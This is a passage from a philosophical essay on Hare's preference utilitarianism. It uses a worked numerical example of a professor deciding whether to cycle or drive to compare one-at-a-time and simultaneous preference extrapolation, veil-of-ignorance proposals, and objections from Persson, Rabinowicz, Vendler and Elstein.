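The exclusion can change the verdict. Take the case in which John is comfortable and wants the professor to drive only on principle. If his preference is external, his -3 drops out and the sum is 4 - 2 = +2, so she ought to cycle. But a preference based on a principle may also be partly personal, since John may mind being one of the students who are kept waiting. Elstein quotes a suggestion by Jan Narveson that ideals should have whatever weight they have as interests. If x is the strength of the personal part of John's preference, the sum is

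4 - x - 2 = 2 - x

and the professor ought to drive only if x is greater than 2. Someone therefore has to work out how much of John's 3 is for himself and how much is for the principle, and John may not know. (A moral ideal of the professor's own would be harder to exclude, because she has it without reflecting anybody else's preference.)

### Preferences about later times

People also have preferences about times when they will no longer hold those preferences. Hare calls these now-for-then preferences. He contrasts them with now-for-now preferences, which concern the present, and then-for-then preferences, which a person will have at a later time about that time.

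In Lebon's example, a liberal learns that he will be brainwashed into extreme right-wing views. He knows he will then want racist policies, but he doesn't now want the government to adopt them at that time. If he is being reasonable, Conditional Reflection fails for him. His present opposition is also a now-for-then preference, since he will have lost it by the time it applies. Lebon contrasts this with learning that in ten years he will prefer coffee to tea. Most people don't much mind which of the two they like, so they are happy for their later selves to get whichever they then prefer. But they do care which political, moral and aesthetic preferences they have.

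*Moral Thinking* neutralises now-for-then preferences by requiring each person to have an overriding preference now for satisfying her other two kinds of preference, now-for-now and then-for-then, as far as possible. This is sensible advice for another of Lebon's characters, who has one more drink although he thinks avoiding the hangover matters more. It seems wrong for the liberal, because it obliges him to side with the racist he will become. Hajdin says the requirement can easily appear ad hoc.

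Hajdin looks for one reason that would cover both external and now-for-then preferences. He points out that suffering is a kind of *frustration* of preferences, not a kind of preference, as Hare's wording implies. As Elstein understands the argument, people take over a preference because they realise what it would be like to have it frustrated. If so, the principle covers only preferences whose frustration the holder could experience. The woman who never hears about Venice doesn't experience any frustration, and neither will the liberal, who by then will be pleased with the new policies.

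Hajdin adds that external and now-for-then preferences are easier to dismiss as ill-formed if genuine examples are rare. Many preferences that look external may really be about the holder's own life. A man who seems to want other people not to be homosexual may want to live in a certain kind of social order, which he vaguely believes homosexuality threatens. On this reading his preference stays in the calculation, but it would need correcting if that belief is false.

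If only frustration that people can experience matters, Hare's theory moves towards hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and pain count. Hare later seemed to accept this, but Elstein does not. He argues that we do not take on the sadist's preference even though the sadist's pleasure is an experience, and that we can sympathise with a woman whose strongest wishes have failed even if she never finds out. The second point is convincing, but it creates a problem for his treatment of Venice, where he relied on the fact that the woman would never find out. If a failure she never discovers can be bad for her, Elstein needs another way to tell which of her wishes concern her own life.

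His restriction gives a plausible result in the liberal's case. The man's present opposition to racist policies and his later support for them are both about how other people should live, so the restriction excludes both, as far as they are external. The outcome then depends on the preferences of the people who would have to live under the policies.

### Daskal's alternative

Hare applied Conditional Reflection to both preferences and prescriptions because he thought that prescriptions express preferences. He also thought that a person could not stand back from the preferences she would have in another position and decide not to endorse them. Daskal separates the two. He is unsure whether she can do this with preferences, but he thinks she can with moral prescriptions. In his version, the deliberator therefore reflects what others would be inclined to prescribe if they were evaluatively informed,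 meaning that they appreciated the relevant values as well as the facts.

This makes a difference when people undervalue themselves. Suppose Mary has been taught since childhood that her time is worth nothing, and she doesn't mind how long she waits. Her number is then 0, the sum is 4 - 3 = +1, and the professor ought to cycle. Mary may be right about the bus timetable and every other ordinary fact, so correcting for false beliefs might leave her 0 unchanged. Daskal allows that the professor can be required to reflect a prescription that gives Mary's interests more weight than Mary does. If the professor gives that prescription a strength of 2 against cycling, the sum returns to -1.

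The professor herself judges that Mary deserves better, and she does so before any balancing begins. Hare could not allow a value judgement at that stage. Daskal accepts that his argument is less ambitious than Hare's. He claims that it places important constraints on moral judgements but does not establish utilitarianism by itself, though it could be part of a larger argument that does.

### Correcting Mary's preference

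Correcting factual beliefs alone can reverse the verdict. Suppose that Mary wants the professor to drive only because she believes that the professor must sign a form for her before eleven o'clock, and that her -2 has nothing to do with disliking the wait. The faculty has extended the deadline to Friday, which the professor knows and Mary does not. If Mary knew, she would prefer, with strength 1, that the professor cycle, because she would have another twenty minutes to prepare for the meeting.

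The professor has a positive reason to think that Mary's preference departs from her interests, so she enters the corrected one. The profile changes from (+4, -3, -2) to (+4, -3, +1), and the sum changes from -1 to

4 - 3 + 1 = +2

She now ought to cycle. A smaller correction would have had the same result. If c is Mary's corrected preference, the sum is 1 + c, which is positive whenever c is above -1.

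However, Mary still has the false belief while she waits, and it may make her quite distressed as eleven o'clock approaches. If the professor's preference against suffering that distress in Mary's position has strength d, the sum is 2 - d, and she ought to drive after all if d is greater than 2. But Elstein points out that the way to end suffering caused by a false belief is to correct the belief. The professor can ask the secretary, who is still on the phone, to tell Mary about the new deadline.

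## Extrapolating one preference at a time

Without the complication of Mary's form, the professor is back to the profile (+4, -3, -2), which she still has to make uniform. Hare never sets out in numbered steps how she should get from this profile to a single preference. Rabinowicz, who is careful to add "If I understand him correctly", reconstructs the method as a kind of trial and error:

1. She takes one preference from the profile. The natural one to start with is the +4 about s1, since that is where she has to act.
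2. She carries it over to every other situation, keeping its sign and strength.
3. In each situation she compares it with the preference she already has there. If the two have the same sign, nothing opposes it. If they have opposite signs, the stronger one wins.
4. If the preference she carried over wins or is unopposed everywhere, she has her moral judgement. If it loses anywhere, she gives it up and tries another preference from the profile.

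Universalizability justifies step 2. If she tries out the judgement that she ought to cycle, she must judge the same about s2 and s3. For Hare, this gives her a preference for cycling in those situations too, and step 3 tests whether she can keep it.

### The motorist and the bicycle

Hare's own example involves only two people. A motorist wants to park, but someone else's bicycle is in the way, and the cyclist would mildly prefer that he leave it alone. Hare gives no numbers, so let the motorist's preference for moving the bicycle be +4 and the cyclist's -1. By Conditional Reflection the motorist's profile is (+4, -1), where the second number is his preference about the situation in which he is the cyclist. He carries the +4 over to that situation, where the balance is

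4 - 1 = +3

He can therefore prescribe moving the bicycle in both situations, and he ought to move it.

Gale's *Hare's Error* quotes a passage in which Hare also considers the case from the side of the bicycle's owner, who could stop the motorist from moving it. The owner's profile is (-1, +4). He first carries the -1 over to the motorist's situation, where the +4 he has about being the motorist outweighs it. He then carries the +4 back to his actual situation, where it outweighs his own -1, and concludes that the motorist ought to move the bicycle. The two men reach the same verdict, as they should if their cases differ only in who is who.

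With two people, one-at-a-time extrapolation always agrees with the utilitarian. When two preferences have opposite signs, their sum has the sign of the stronger one, which is also the one that survives. If they are equally strong, neither survives and the sum is zero.

Hare saw no reason to treat this case differently from a conflict within one person. If the motorist owned the bicycle, and moving it was a moderate nuisance but being unable to park was a great one, he would move it. Once he has taken on the cyclist's preference, Hare thought, both preferences are his and he can weigh them in the same way.

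Gale objects that universalizability requires the motorist only to treat like cases alike, and he could do that without weighing the two preferences equally. He might hold, for instance, that in any dispute over property the owner's preference counts double. If the cyclist's preference were -3, equal weights would give 4 - 3 = +1 and double weight would give 4 - 6 = -2, so the two rules would disagree about the bicycle. Universalizability allows both rules, since neither names an individual. Hare's best reply is that the weights come from Conditional Reflection, which gives the motorist a preference exactly as strong as the cyclist's. But this reply assumes that strength alone should settle a conflict between preferences, which a defender of the double-weight rule denies.

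### Do the preferences conflict at all?

The professor's case differs in an important way from that of the motorist's own bicycle. The motorist faces both nuisances in the same situation and cannot avoid both, whereas the professor's preferences concern three different situations. If she cycles this morning, she satisfies her +4 preference about s1. She does not frustrate her -3 preference, because it concerns what should happen if she were in John's position, and she isn't. Nor does she frustrate her -2 preference, which concerns Mary's position.

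People often have preferences like this without any conflict. A woman who wants to walk home if it is dry and take the bus if it rains only has to check the weather, not work out which wish is stronger.

This is the No-Conflict Problem, the objection that preferences about different situations do not oppose each other, so there is nothing to balance. Rabinowicz credits it to G. F. Schueler (1984) and Ingmar Persson (1989). Rønnow-Rasmussen notes that McDermott had already made the point about cases with several people in 1983.

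Elstein thinks Schueler misread Hare. As he reports the complaint, Hare compares a categorical preference, about what to do in the actual case, with a hypothetical one, about what should happen if the deliberator were the other person. The two cannot conflict if the deliberator is not in fact the other person. Elstein replies that Hare does not compare them at that point. He universalizes first, and this gives the deliberator a second preference about the hypothetical case. For the professor and John alone, the order is as follows:

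| | Preference about s1 | Preferences about s2 |
|---|---|---|
| After Conditional Reflection | +4 | -3 |
| After universalizing "I ought to cycle" | +4 | +4 and -3 |

The +4 and the -3 in the bottom right-hand cell are both about s2. Whatever happened in s2, one of them would go unsatisfied, so they really conflict.

Hare's text partly supports both sides. In the passage Elstein relies on, Hare says that the judgement "I ought to do this to him" commits the speaker to a prescription for the case in which he is the victim, and that this prescription is inconsistent with the one he acquires by representing the victim's position. This is exactly the order Elstein gives. But in the passage about the motorist, Hare weighs his "original desire" to move the bicycle directly against his desire about the case in which he is the cyclist, and doesn't mention carrying either desire over. A reader who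 took that passage as the whole argument would be right to object as Schueler did. Elstein reads the argument better, though Hare's presentation made the mistake easy to make. Rabinowicz is also closer to Elstein than his credit to Schueler suggests, because he raises the problem against a version of the argument that leaves out universalizability, and then uses extrapolation to create the missing conflict.

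The conflict lasts only while the professor is trying to make a moral judgement. Wanting to cycle does not commit her to anything about s2, so if she stops claiming that she *ought* to cycle, she loses the +4 about s2 and can cycle without conflict. Hare could accept this, since he had conceded that his argument does not bind people who make no moral judgements.

It is less clear why the preference she carries over should keep its full strength. Universalizability requires an identical judgement about s2, but her judgement about s1 may be weaker than her wish to cycle. She may badly want to cycle this morning and yet only half-heartedly accept that professors in her position ought to cycle. If that judgement had strength 2, it would be outweighed by the -3 in s2. Hare identifies the judgement with a preference, but it does not follow that this preference is as strong as her original wish.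 The method needs the extra assumption that it is, which the examples below grant.

### What happens with three people

Persson's more damaging objection is that the method goes wrong as soon as a third person is involved. In his version of the motorist case, as Rønnow-Rasmussen presents it, the motorist wants a spot where two cyclists each want to leave their bicycles. The professor and her two students are in the same position. These are the results of trying each of her preferences in turn:

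| Preference she carries over | In s1 | In s2 | In s3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4, from s1 | already there | outweighs -3 | outweighs -2 | survives |
| -3, from s2 | loses to +4 | already there | agrees with -2 | she gives it up |
| -2, from s3 | loses to +4 | agrees with -3 | already there | she gives it up |

Only the +4 survives, so it doesn't matter which preference she tries first. In s2 the balance is 4 - 3 = +1, and in s3 it is 4 - 2 = +2. She prescribes cycling for all three situations, although the utilitarian sum is -1 and she ought to drive.

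The error can be as large as one likes. Suppose a hundred students are waiting, each with a preference of -3. The professor now has a hundred role-reversed situations to consider, and in every one of them her +4 meets a single -3 and outweighs it by 1. She cycles. The utilitarian sum is

4 - 300 = -296

In general, a preference survives if and only if it is stronger than every preference on the opposite side. So the method decides in favour of the person with the strongest single preference, no matter how many people agree or disagree with them. If the strongest preferences on the two sides are equal, none survives.

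Hare did not expect this, because he thought that conflicts between any number of people reduce to conflicts within one. After working through the motorist case, he wrote that multilateral cases "now present less difficulty than at first appeared". He was right that all the preferences now belong to one person, but they are not all about the same situation. She occupies a single position in each situation, since she cannot be both John and Mary at the same time. She therefore never has both the -3 and the -2 about the same situation, and never compares her +4 with the two of them together.

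### When someone else has the strongest preference

In the original example the professor's own preference is the strongest. A different profile brings out a disagreement over what Hare's method is. Suppose John wants her to cycle, because he hopes to borrow the bicycle this afternoon, and his preference is as strong as hers. Mary wants her to drive, and feels slightly more strongly about it than either of them. The profile is (+4, +4, -5), and the utilitarian sum is

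4 + 4 - 5 = +3

so the professor ought to cycle.

Rabinowicz does not discuss this profile, but his method gives a definite answer. The professor first carries over her own +4. In s2 it agrees with the preference she already has, but in s3 the -5 outweighs it. She then carries over the +4 about John's position, which the -5 also outweighs in s3. That leaves the -5, which gives a balance of -5 + 4 = -1 in both s1 and s2. The -5 prevails in every case, so she ought to drive. This time the method errs in the other direction, by letting one person outweigh two who together care more.

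Elstein describes a case of the same form and gets a different result. On his reading of Hare, the professor can prescribe neither cycling nor driving. She cannot judge that she ought to cycle, because in s3 the -5 outweighs the preference she carries over. She also cannot judge that she ought to drive, because in s2 both her own preference and the one she has taken on from John are for cycling. Elstein says it seems to follow that the act is morally optional, and he calls such results absurd. That seems right, at least in this case, because all three people care which she does and two of them want the same thing.

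The readings differ over which preferences the professor may carry from one situation to another. Rabinowicz lets her try every preference in the profile, including those she has only about being someone else. She can therefore apply the -5 to s2, where it outweighs John's +4. On Elstein's reading, she universalizes only her own original preference and compares it with one other person's at a time. Mary's preference counts only in s3, so the professor ignores it when she considers s2. The two readings agree about (+4, -3, -2) because its strongest preference is the one the professor started with.

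Hare's motorist example does not settle which reading is right. When the deliberator owns the bicycle, he ends up siding with the motorist against his own preference. This fits naturally with Rabinowicz's account, since the +4 he acquired must prevail in his actual situation too. But Elstein also thinks that in a two-person case, a deliberator whose preference loses will judge against it. With only one other person, nobody is left out of the comparison, so the two readings cannot give different verdicts.

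On Elstein's reading, the verdict also depends on who is deliberating, which looks worse for Hare than a merely non-utilitarian verdict. Suppose Mary asks whether the professor ought to cycle. Her original preference is -5, and it outweighs a +4 each time when she puts herself in the professor's position and then in John's. She concludes that the professor ought to drive. The professor, asking the same question about the same three preferences, reaches no conclusion. Universalizability was supposed to make it irrelevant who is deliberating. On Rabinowicz's reading, Mary and the professor would agree, though on the wrong answer.

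Adding options makes the problem worse. Elstein mentions a case in which three people each favour a different one of three options, and says the same deadlock can arise even if one preference is much stronger than the others. Suppose the professor could also take the bus. She mildly prefers to cycle, Mary mildly prefers that the professor take the bus, and John very strongly wants the professor to drive. In s2 driving easily beats cycling. In s3 the professor compares only cycling with the bus, so John's strong preference has no influence. No option wins in both situations.

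On either reading, preferences on the same side are never added together. In (+4, -3, -2), the professor weighs each student's preference separately against her own +4. In (+4, +4, -5), the two preferences for cycling cannot be combined against Mary's -5. Each additional person gives the professor another situation to consider, but adds nothing to either side in the situations she already has. A utilitarian sum requires all the preferences to apply to the same situation, which never happens when they are carried over one at a time.

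Hare could not simply tell the professor to add up her preferences about the different positions. A reviewer of his *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books points out that there is more than one way to combine such preferences, so the step from them to a universal preference is not a logical one. Extrapolating one preference at a time is an example, since it respects universalizability and the professor still cycles to the office. Persson suggested using a veil of ignorance to combine the preferences, Hare answered with his own proposal in 1989, and Elstein would have the professor carry over all of them at once.

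## Three attempts to make the preferences conflict

The woman who wants to walk if it is dry and take the bus if it rains has no conflict if she can check the weather before choosing. If she must decide the night before, she has one, because a single decision has to serve for both kinds of weather. She then has to consider how much she would mind a wet walk or a bus ride in sunshine, and how likely it is to rain. Persson's remedy for the No-Conflict Problem puts the professor in the same position, except that the professor is uncertain about who she is rather than about the weather.

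### Pretending not to know who one is

Persson borrowed the device from Harsanyi, who had proposed it in 1953, and John Rawls made it famous as the "veil of ignorance". As Rabinowicz describes the procedure, the professor first forms her profile in the usual way. She then pretends not to know which of s1, s2 and s3 is actual, treats them as equally probable, and chooses the action with the higher expected value. To find this value, she multiplies the strength of each preference by the probability of the situation it concerns and adds up the results. For cycling this gives

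(1/3 × 4) + (1/3 × -3) + (1/3 × -2) = (4 - 3 - 2)/3 = -1/3

For driving it gives +1/3, so she drives.

Her profile is the same as before, but the -3 and the -2 now count together because both are possible losses from one decision. With n people, the expected value is the utilitarian sum divided by n, so the expected value and the sum always have the same sign.

The result depends on the probabilities being equal. Let p be the probability that she is the professor, and split the rest evenly between the students. The expected value of cycling is then

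4p - 2.5(1 - p) = 6.5p - 2.5

which is positive when p is above 5/13, or about 0.38. She would therefore cycle if she thought herself only somewhat more likely to be the professor than to be John. Persson needs a premise that sets the probabilities, as well as one that takes away her knowledge of who she is. He combines the two in what he calls the Principle of Equal Probability.

How she chooses under uncertainty also matters. Rawls rejected expected value behind the veil and favoured making the worst outcome as good as possible, though he was choosing principles for a whole society rather than making an individual decision. The professor's worst outcome is -3 if she cycles (in John's position) and -4 if she drives (in her own), so by Rawls's rule she would cycle.

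Persson saw that his principle did not fit Hare's theory. Hare holds that a rational person forms her preferences on all the relevant information she has, whereas the principle requires one "to seal oneself off from certain pieces of information" about who is who. Hare also wanted to keep make-believe out of moral reasoning. Rabinowicz sums up the difficulty as "pretence in, pretence out", meaning that a person who only pretends to accept the premises will not really accept the conclusion. The professor knows that she is at home with a bicycle, so once she stops pretending, the probability of s1 is 1 and the expected value of cycling is +4.

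Rabinowicz also doubts that she could keep up the pretence while deciding what to do. Harsanyi had in mind an ideal observer, who judges the case from outside. But the professor is deciding whether to get on her bicycle, and she can hardly do that while pretending she may be one of the people waiting for her to arrive.

She could avoid pretending by treating the calculation as a prediction that she would prefer to drive if she did not know who she was. She can sincerely believe this, but by Conditional Reflection it gives her only a present preference about the case in which she doesn't know who she is, and this morning she does know. To apply the result to this morning, she would have to accept that people ought to do what they would choose if they did not know who they were. Many people find that an attractive ideal of fairness, but it is a moral premise, and Hare meant the argument to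 work without moral premises.

### Treating every position as real

Hare agreed with Persson about the pretence and offered a different solution in 1989, which Rønnow-Rasmussen sets out in detail. Persson had objected that the motorist's preferences concern different possible worlds. Hare answered that a single world could contain all three positions. Nobody can occupy two of them at once, but the same person could occupy each in turn, in successive situations with the same universal properties. The professor would then live through the same morning three times, first as herself, then as John and then as Mary.

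Hare anticipated the objection that the person who waits as John would not be the professor, because neither her body nor her memories would continue into John's life. So he supposed that episodes might recur in cycles, after intervals in which the original people no longer exist. He thought someone could imagine occupying all the roles in turn despite these interruptions. He also suggested that the motorist might suppose he was going to *dream* that he was in each situation.

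Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that the argument would now convince only people who share a controversial view of personal identity. This is a real weakness, because Hare wanted the argument to rest on logic and ordinary facts. But his more serious objection is that the preferences still do not conflict. If the three mornings all belong to one world, the professor can want to cycle on the first, and want whoever is the professor on the other two to drive. All three wishes can come true. The original question was what the motorist should do on one occasion, when three people want different things, not on several successive occasions.

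The wishes would conflict if she had to choose one policy for all three mornings. A policy of cycling every time would score 4 - 3 - 2 = -1, so she would prefer one of driving. But only universalizability gives her a reason to want a single policy. Rabinowicz (2010), in *Odwracanie ról* ("Role Reversals"), points out that universalizability applies to situations that differ only in who occupies which role, whether or not they belong to the same world. If universalizability creates the conflict, Hare does not need recurring mornings.

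Rabinowicz was replying to Krzysztof Saja, who had translated his 2009 paper into Polish and written a defence of Hare. Saja thinks Hare was right to reject the veil, because a rational decision requires full knowledge. He proposes that the professor instead imagine being in everyone's position and treat each of s1, s2 and s3 as 100 per cent probable. In this way she takes the hypothetical situations as seriously as the actual one, which Saja thinks universalizability requires. Her calculation is

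(1 × 4) + (1 × -3) + (1 × -2) = -1

This is three times the figure behind the veil, so Saja's proposal and Persson's always give the same verdict. The probabilities add up to 3, which would be impossible if the situations were alternatives, so she has to suppose that all of them occur.

The agent knows that the hypothetical situations are not actual. Rabinowicz asks why a theory that forbids her to feign ignorance of a truth should allow her to feign knowledge of a falsehood. It is hard to see an answer. He accepts that whether a situation is actual or hypothetical makes no moral difference, but then there is no point in supposing that the hypothetical situations are actual. Even if they were, her preferences would still be about different situations, so satisfying one would not frustrate another.

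Saja also considers a version in which the professor only imagines a world that contains all three situations, without believing that she lives in it. This avoids the pretence, but any verdict she reaches is about the imagined world. Rabinowicz doubts that she can apply it to the actual world without showing that the two are alike in every morally relevant respect, and one difference may well be relevant. In the imagined world, the professor gives up her ride and later benefits, as a student, when someone else gives up theirs, but in the actual world nobody repays her. If the members of a group take turns in a role that allows them to make a sacrifice for the others, morality may require the sacrifice of each, because each can point out that the others owe it too. It is less clear that morality requires it if only one member will ever have the role.

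Hare's appeal to dreams creates another difficulty, because Conditional Reflection is doubtful for preferences that a person has only in dreams. Rabinowicz imagines dreaming that he is a prisoner who desperately wants to be free. When he thinks about this dream while awake, he need not want to be released in it equally badly, since what happens to him in a dream matters less. Suppose the professor likewise gives her dreams of being John and Mary only half the weight of waking life. The sum is then 4 - 1.5 - 1 = +1.5, and she ought to cycle.

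Hare would insist on full weight, because he thinks that only experiences matter and that a vivid dream can be as unpleasant as the real thing. Rabinowicz replies that this is Hare's personal view and is not generally accepted, so it can't settle how far Conditional Reflection extends. The view is least plausible when John is sitting comfortably with his novel and wants the professor to drive only because he thinks professors should be punctual, since no professor is late if she only dreams that she is John.

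### One situation seen from several places

The philosopher Zeno Vendler denied that there were several situations. In "Changing Places?" (1988), he argued that when the professor imagines being John, she imagines the same morning as John experiences it, without moving herself into his body or mixing the two of them together. He wrote, "I do not touch the world: I merely switch perspectives on it."

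Vendler's argument relies on David Hume's observation that nobody finds an "I" among their experiences. Once the professor has imagined all of John's experiences, including his boredom and his wish that she would hurry up, there is no further "I" for her to add. Vendler calls the "I" an "empty frame of consciousness indifferent to content". Velleman quotes a related argument from Vendler's *The Matter of Minds* (1984). When Vendler imagines being Ronald Reagan, he cannot be imagining that he and Reagan are the same man, because that is patently impossible and so cannot be imagined. Velleman uses the example of Napoleon, and says that to imagine being Napoleon is simply to imagine some situation as Napoleon experiences it.

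All this applies only when the professor imagines *being* John. Wirling (2014), in *Imagining Oneself Being Someone Else*, distinguishes this from imagining oneself in another person's situation. The professor does the latter at Mackie's second stage, where she keeps her own tastes. She then imagines a change in the world, because someone with her temperament is now in John's place. Hare needs her to take on John's temperament too, which makes it much harder to say what has changed.

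Elstein's explanation is that the actual situation and the role-reversed ones share all their universal properties. To be different situations, they would have to differ in some non-universal property, such as being this particular person. Philosophers call such a property a haecceity, and many doubt that there are any. If there are none, s1 and s2 are a single situation. In *Moral Thinking*, Hare had written that the two situations are different although they share their universal properties, but Elstein reports that Hare indicated in 1988 that he had not meant to disagree with Vendler about this.

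If Vendler is right, the No-Conflict Problem disappears. The professor's +4, -3 and -2 are all about whether she cycles this morning, so cycling satisfies one and frustrates the other two. She can balance them as she would any three wishes of her own. They add up to -1, so she drives, without having to pretend anything or carry a preference from one situation to another. The students' preferences also count together, which they never did when she extrapolated her preferences one at a time.

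### Whom self-concern covers

Rabinowicz finds Vendler's view of the thought experiment very attractive but thinks it weakens Hare's argument. To balance the three preferences, the professor must have all of them at once, from her own point of view. If she only looks at the morning from John's position and then returns to her own, she might not keep his preference. Hare relied on Conditional Reflection to give her a lasting preference of her own. Rabinowicz thinks this principle expresses self-concern, the care a well-integrated person has for herself. The principle covers hypothetical cases because she cares what would happen to her in them.

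She might care about a particular person, or about an empty frame of consciousness that could hold anybody's experiences. If she cares about a particular person, her self-concern has no bearing on John's view of the morning, since on Vendler's account she isn't imagining anything that happens to *her*. Conditional Reflection then doesn't apply, so she acquires neither the -3 nor the -2 and is left with only her original preference of +4. She knows that the students want her to drive, but she already knew that from the secretary's call.

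Hare therefore seems to face a dilemma. If the professor imagines being John by imagining a different situation in which *she* is waiting, she has reason to adopt the preference she would have there, but that preference does not conflict with her wish to cycle this morning. If she instead imagines the same situation from John's point of view, his preference conflicts with hers, but she has no reason to adopt it.

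Saja replies that, on his reading of Hare, "I" can refer to someone with none of the speaker's present characteristics. It is also prescriptive, so anyone who thinks of John's experiences as "mine" is already concerned about them. Rabinowicz agrees that this is Hare's position but thinks it "too easy to be true". He accepts that self-concern extends to situations very different from his own. He could have had a different job, wife, name or character, and he can care now about what would happen to him then. If he broke a leg he would want a doctor, so he now wants one to be available in case he does, and carries a mobile phone. Evolution would favour people who plan ahead like this, and might even favour concern about situations they think impossible, because they could be wrong. But in all these cases the person he is concerned about is still Włodek Rabinowicz.

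Rabinowicz thinks the connection between "I" and concern is causal. People nearly always use "I" for the person they are, and they care about that person, so the word comes to arouse concern even when they use it to imagine being someone else. But they can resist this effect. Rabinowicz gives the example of someone who intends to rob Jones and says that if he were Jones he would take it very badly, but that he doesn't care about Jones. The speaker does not contradict himself. Rabinowicz compares this with a remark that Jones is not drunk today, which suggests that Jones is often drunk. The speaker can cancel that suggestion without contradiction by adding that Jones wasn't drunk on other days either.

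The robber seems to have empathy without sympathy, since he can put himself in Jones's place but feels no concern for him. Saja accepts that such people exist but denies that they are counterexamples. In his view, empathy is third-person knowledge of what *someone else* prefers, whereas Hare's thought experiment requires first-person knowledge of what *I* would prefer from that person's perspective. The robber has only third-person knowledge, so he has not carried out the thought experiment.

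Rabinowicz doubts that anyone can empathise without putting themselves in the other person's place. He appeals to simulation theories of empathy, which hold that we work out what another person feels or will do by running our own decision-making system "off-line", disconnected from action, as a model of theirs. Defenders of these theories describe this process in much the same words as Hare uses for his thought experiments.

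Simulation theories may be wrong, but they show how someone could be very good at taking another person's perspective and remain unmoved. A robber who simulates Jones's fear off-line can use it to predict that Jones will hand over the money, yet feel no wish to stop. Saja could refuse to call this first-person imagination unless it also produced concern. But then he would be defending the thought experiment as Hare defended Conditional Reflection, by appealing to a special sense of a word (in Hare's case, "know"), and the robber could ask why he should engage in that kind of imagination. Rabinowicz admits he isn't sure which of them is right. His objection seems the stronger, since Saja needs *every* case of putting oneself in another's place to bring concern, and a single exception would refute him.

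### Impartiality and centred worlds

Elstein also rejects Vendler's argument, but because it makes no use of universalizability. Vendler said he could make no sense of how Hare used that principle. If the professor acquires the students' preferences merely by understanding them, and they immediately conflict with her own, she will have to balance them all even if she has no interest in morality. Anyone who understood what a preference was would then be committed to utilitarianism. Elstein calls this absurd, and it would also contradict Hare's concession that his argument does not bind people who make no moral judgements.

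According to Elstein, Vendler avoids this result by assuming that morality requires indifference between the points of view of the people involved. This assumption is a substantive principle of impartiality. Hare could not simply adopt it, because he was trying to derive impartiality from universalizability and Conditional Reflection, without relying on moral premises.

Nor is impartiality enough for utilitarianism. Elstein points out that someone can be impartial between people without settling conflicts between them in the way she settles conflicts among her own wishes. Each of the rules below treats all positions alike, but no two of them agree about both profiles:

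| Rule | (+4, -3, -2) | (+4, -2, -1) |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the strengths | drive | cycle |
| Count heads | drive | drive |
| Satisfy the strongest single preference | cycle | cycle |

Vendler would have to explain why the professor should follow the first rule. Hare's explanation was that all the preferences have become her own, but Rabinowicz disputes that claim in his objection about self-concern.

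Elstein does not think that Vendler's metaphysics, as opposed to his argument, threatens Hare. He uses centred worlds, which pair a world with a point of view and which Greaves and Lederman also rely on. Even if Vendler is right that the professor imagines only one possible world when she imagines being John or Mary, she still imagines three centred worlds, centred on herself, John and Mary. If s1, s2 and s3 are these centred worlds, universalizability and Conditional Reflection can apply to them just as they applied to hypothetical situations. Elstein adds that prudence, too, is about centred worlds. Someone who wants to avoid a toothache cares whether the toothache is hers, not just how many toothaches the world contains.

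This answers the worry that there is only one situation for the professor to have preferences about, but it is less clear that it answers the worry about self-concern. When Rabinowicz carries a phone in case he breaks his leg, he is thinking of a world centred on himself. The professor is thinking of a world centred on John rather than on her, so Rabinowicz could ask again why she should adopt the preference she finds there. Elstein answers that thinking of someone as "I" means taking on that person's interests. A reader who thinks that self-concern is concern for a particular person will not accept this.

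Centred worlds also bring back the No-Conflict Problem. The professor is choosing between two worlds centred on herself, one in which she cycles and one in which she drives. Her preference of -3 is between worlds centred on John, and her preference of -2 is between worlds centred on Mary. Neither is between her own two worlds, so she needs universalizability to apply them to her choice.

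## Extrapolating every preference at once

Elstein uses universalizability to bring all three preferences to bear on the same choice. In private correspondence he suggested to Rabinowicz that the professor carry over every preference in her profile before balancing any of them. Rabinowicz published the idea in 2009 as "simultaneous preference extrapolation", and Elstein gave his own defence of it in 2013. The method has four steps:

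1. The professor forms her profile, (+4, -3, -2), as before.
2. She carries each of these preferences over to every other situation, keeping its sign and strength.
3. In each situation she adds up all the preferences she now has about it.
4. The total is the same in every situation, and it is her moral judgement.

| Situation | Preference she already had | Preferences she carries over | Balance |
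|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | +4 | -3 and -2 | -1 |
| s2 | -3 | +4 and -2 | -1 |
| s3 | -2 | +4 and -3 | -1 |

Her uniform preference is (-1, -1, -1), so she drives, as the utilitarian says she should. When she extrapolated one preference at a time, her +4 outweighed the single opposing preference in each role-reversed situation. Now every situation includes both opposing preferences, which together outweigh her +4.

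### The general case

Elstein states the argument for any number of people. Agents A1 to An have preferences P1 to Pn about an action that A1 could perform, and A1 is the one deliberating. For each person Ak there is a situation sk in which she occupies that person's position and would have the preference Pk. By Conditional Reflection, she now has Pk about sk. But sk has the same universal properties as s1, so if she universalizes Pk she must have it about s1 too. Once she has done this for everyone, she has P1 to Pn all about the actual situation, where they conflict. She balances them as she would any conflicting wishes of her own, and the result depends on

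P1 + P2 + … + Pn

This reverses the direction of Hare's argument. Hare's deliberator extends her own judgement to the other person's situation, while Elstein's extrapolates the other people's preferences to her own situation, all at once. Elstein at first believed that Hare had meant this, but Rabinowicz convinced him that it was partly a reconstruction.

The method also deals with (+4, +4, -5), the profile in which the professor and John want her to cycle and Mary, slightly more strongly, wants her to drive. In s1 the balance is now

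4 + 4 - 5 = +3

and she ought to cycle. She can't stop there, though. If she carried the preferences back to s1 only, she would still have nothing but the -5 about s3, and her +3 would lose to it as soon as she tried to prescribe cycling there as well. She has to carry all three preferences to s3 too. Rabinowicz's presentation does this from the start. Elstein's formal statement mentions only s1, but he justifies the step by saying that a reason in one of these situations is a reason in all of them, which comes to the same thing.

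The order of the numbers makes no difference to their sum, so Mary would reach the same answer if she asked what the professor ought to do. The deadlock over the bus also disappears. Suppose the professor prefers cycling to the other two options with strength 1, Mary prefers the bus with strength 1, and John prefers driving with strength 5. Every situation now contains all three preferences, so driving comes out best in each.

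### Accepting prescriptions that conflict

After step 2 the professor seems to accept both that she ought to cycle and that she ought not to. Rabinowicz explains that these judgements are pro tanto, meaning that each counts for or against cycling in one respect and keeps its weight even when others outweigh it. She ought to cycle insofar as she wants the ride, and ought not to insofar as she would dislike waiting in John's position or in Mary's. To be universal, each judgement must identify the relevant person by role. The reason can be "because the professor with the bicycle wants to", which also holds in s2 and s3, where somebody else is that professor, but not "because *I* want to".

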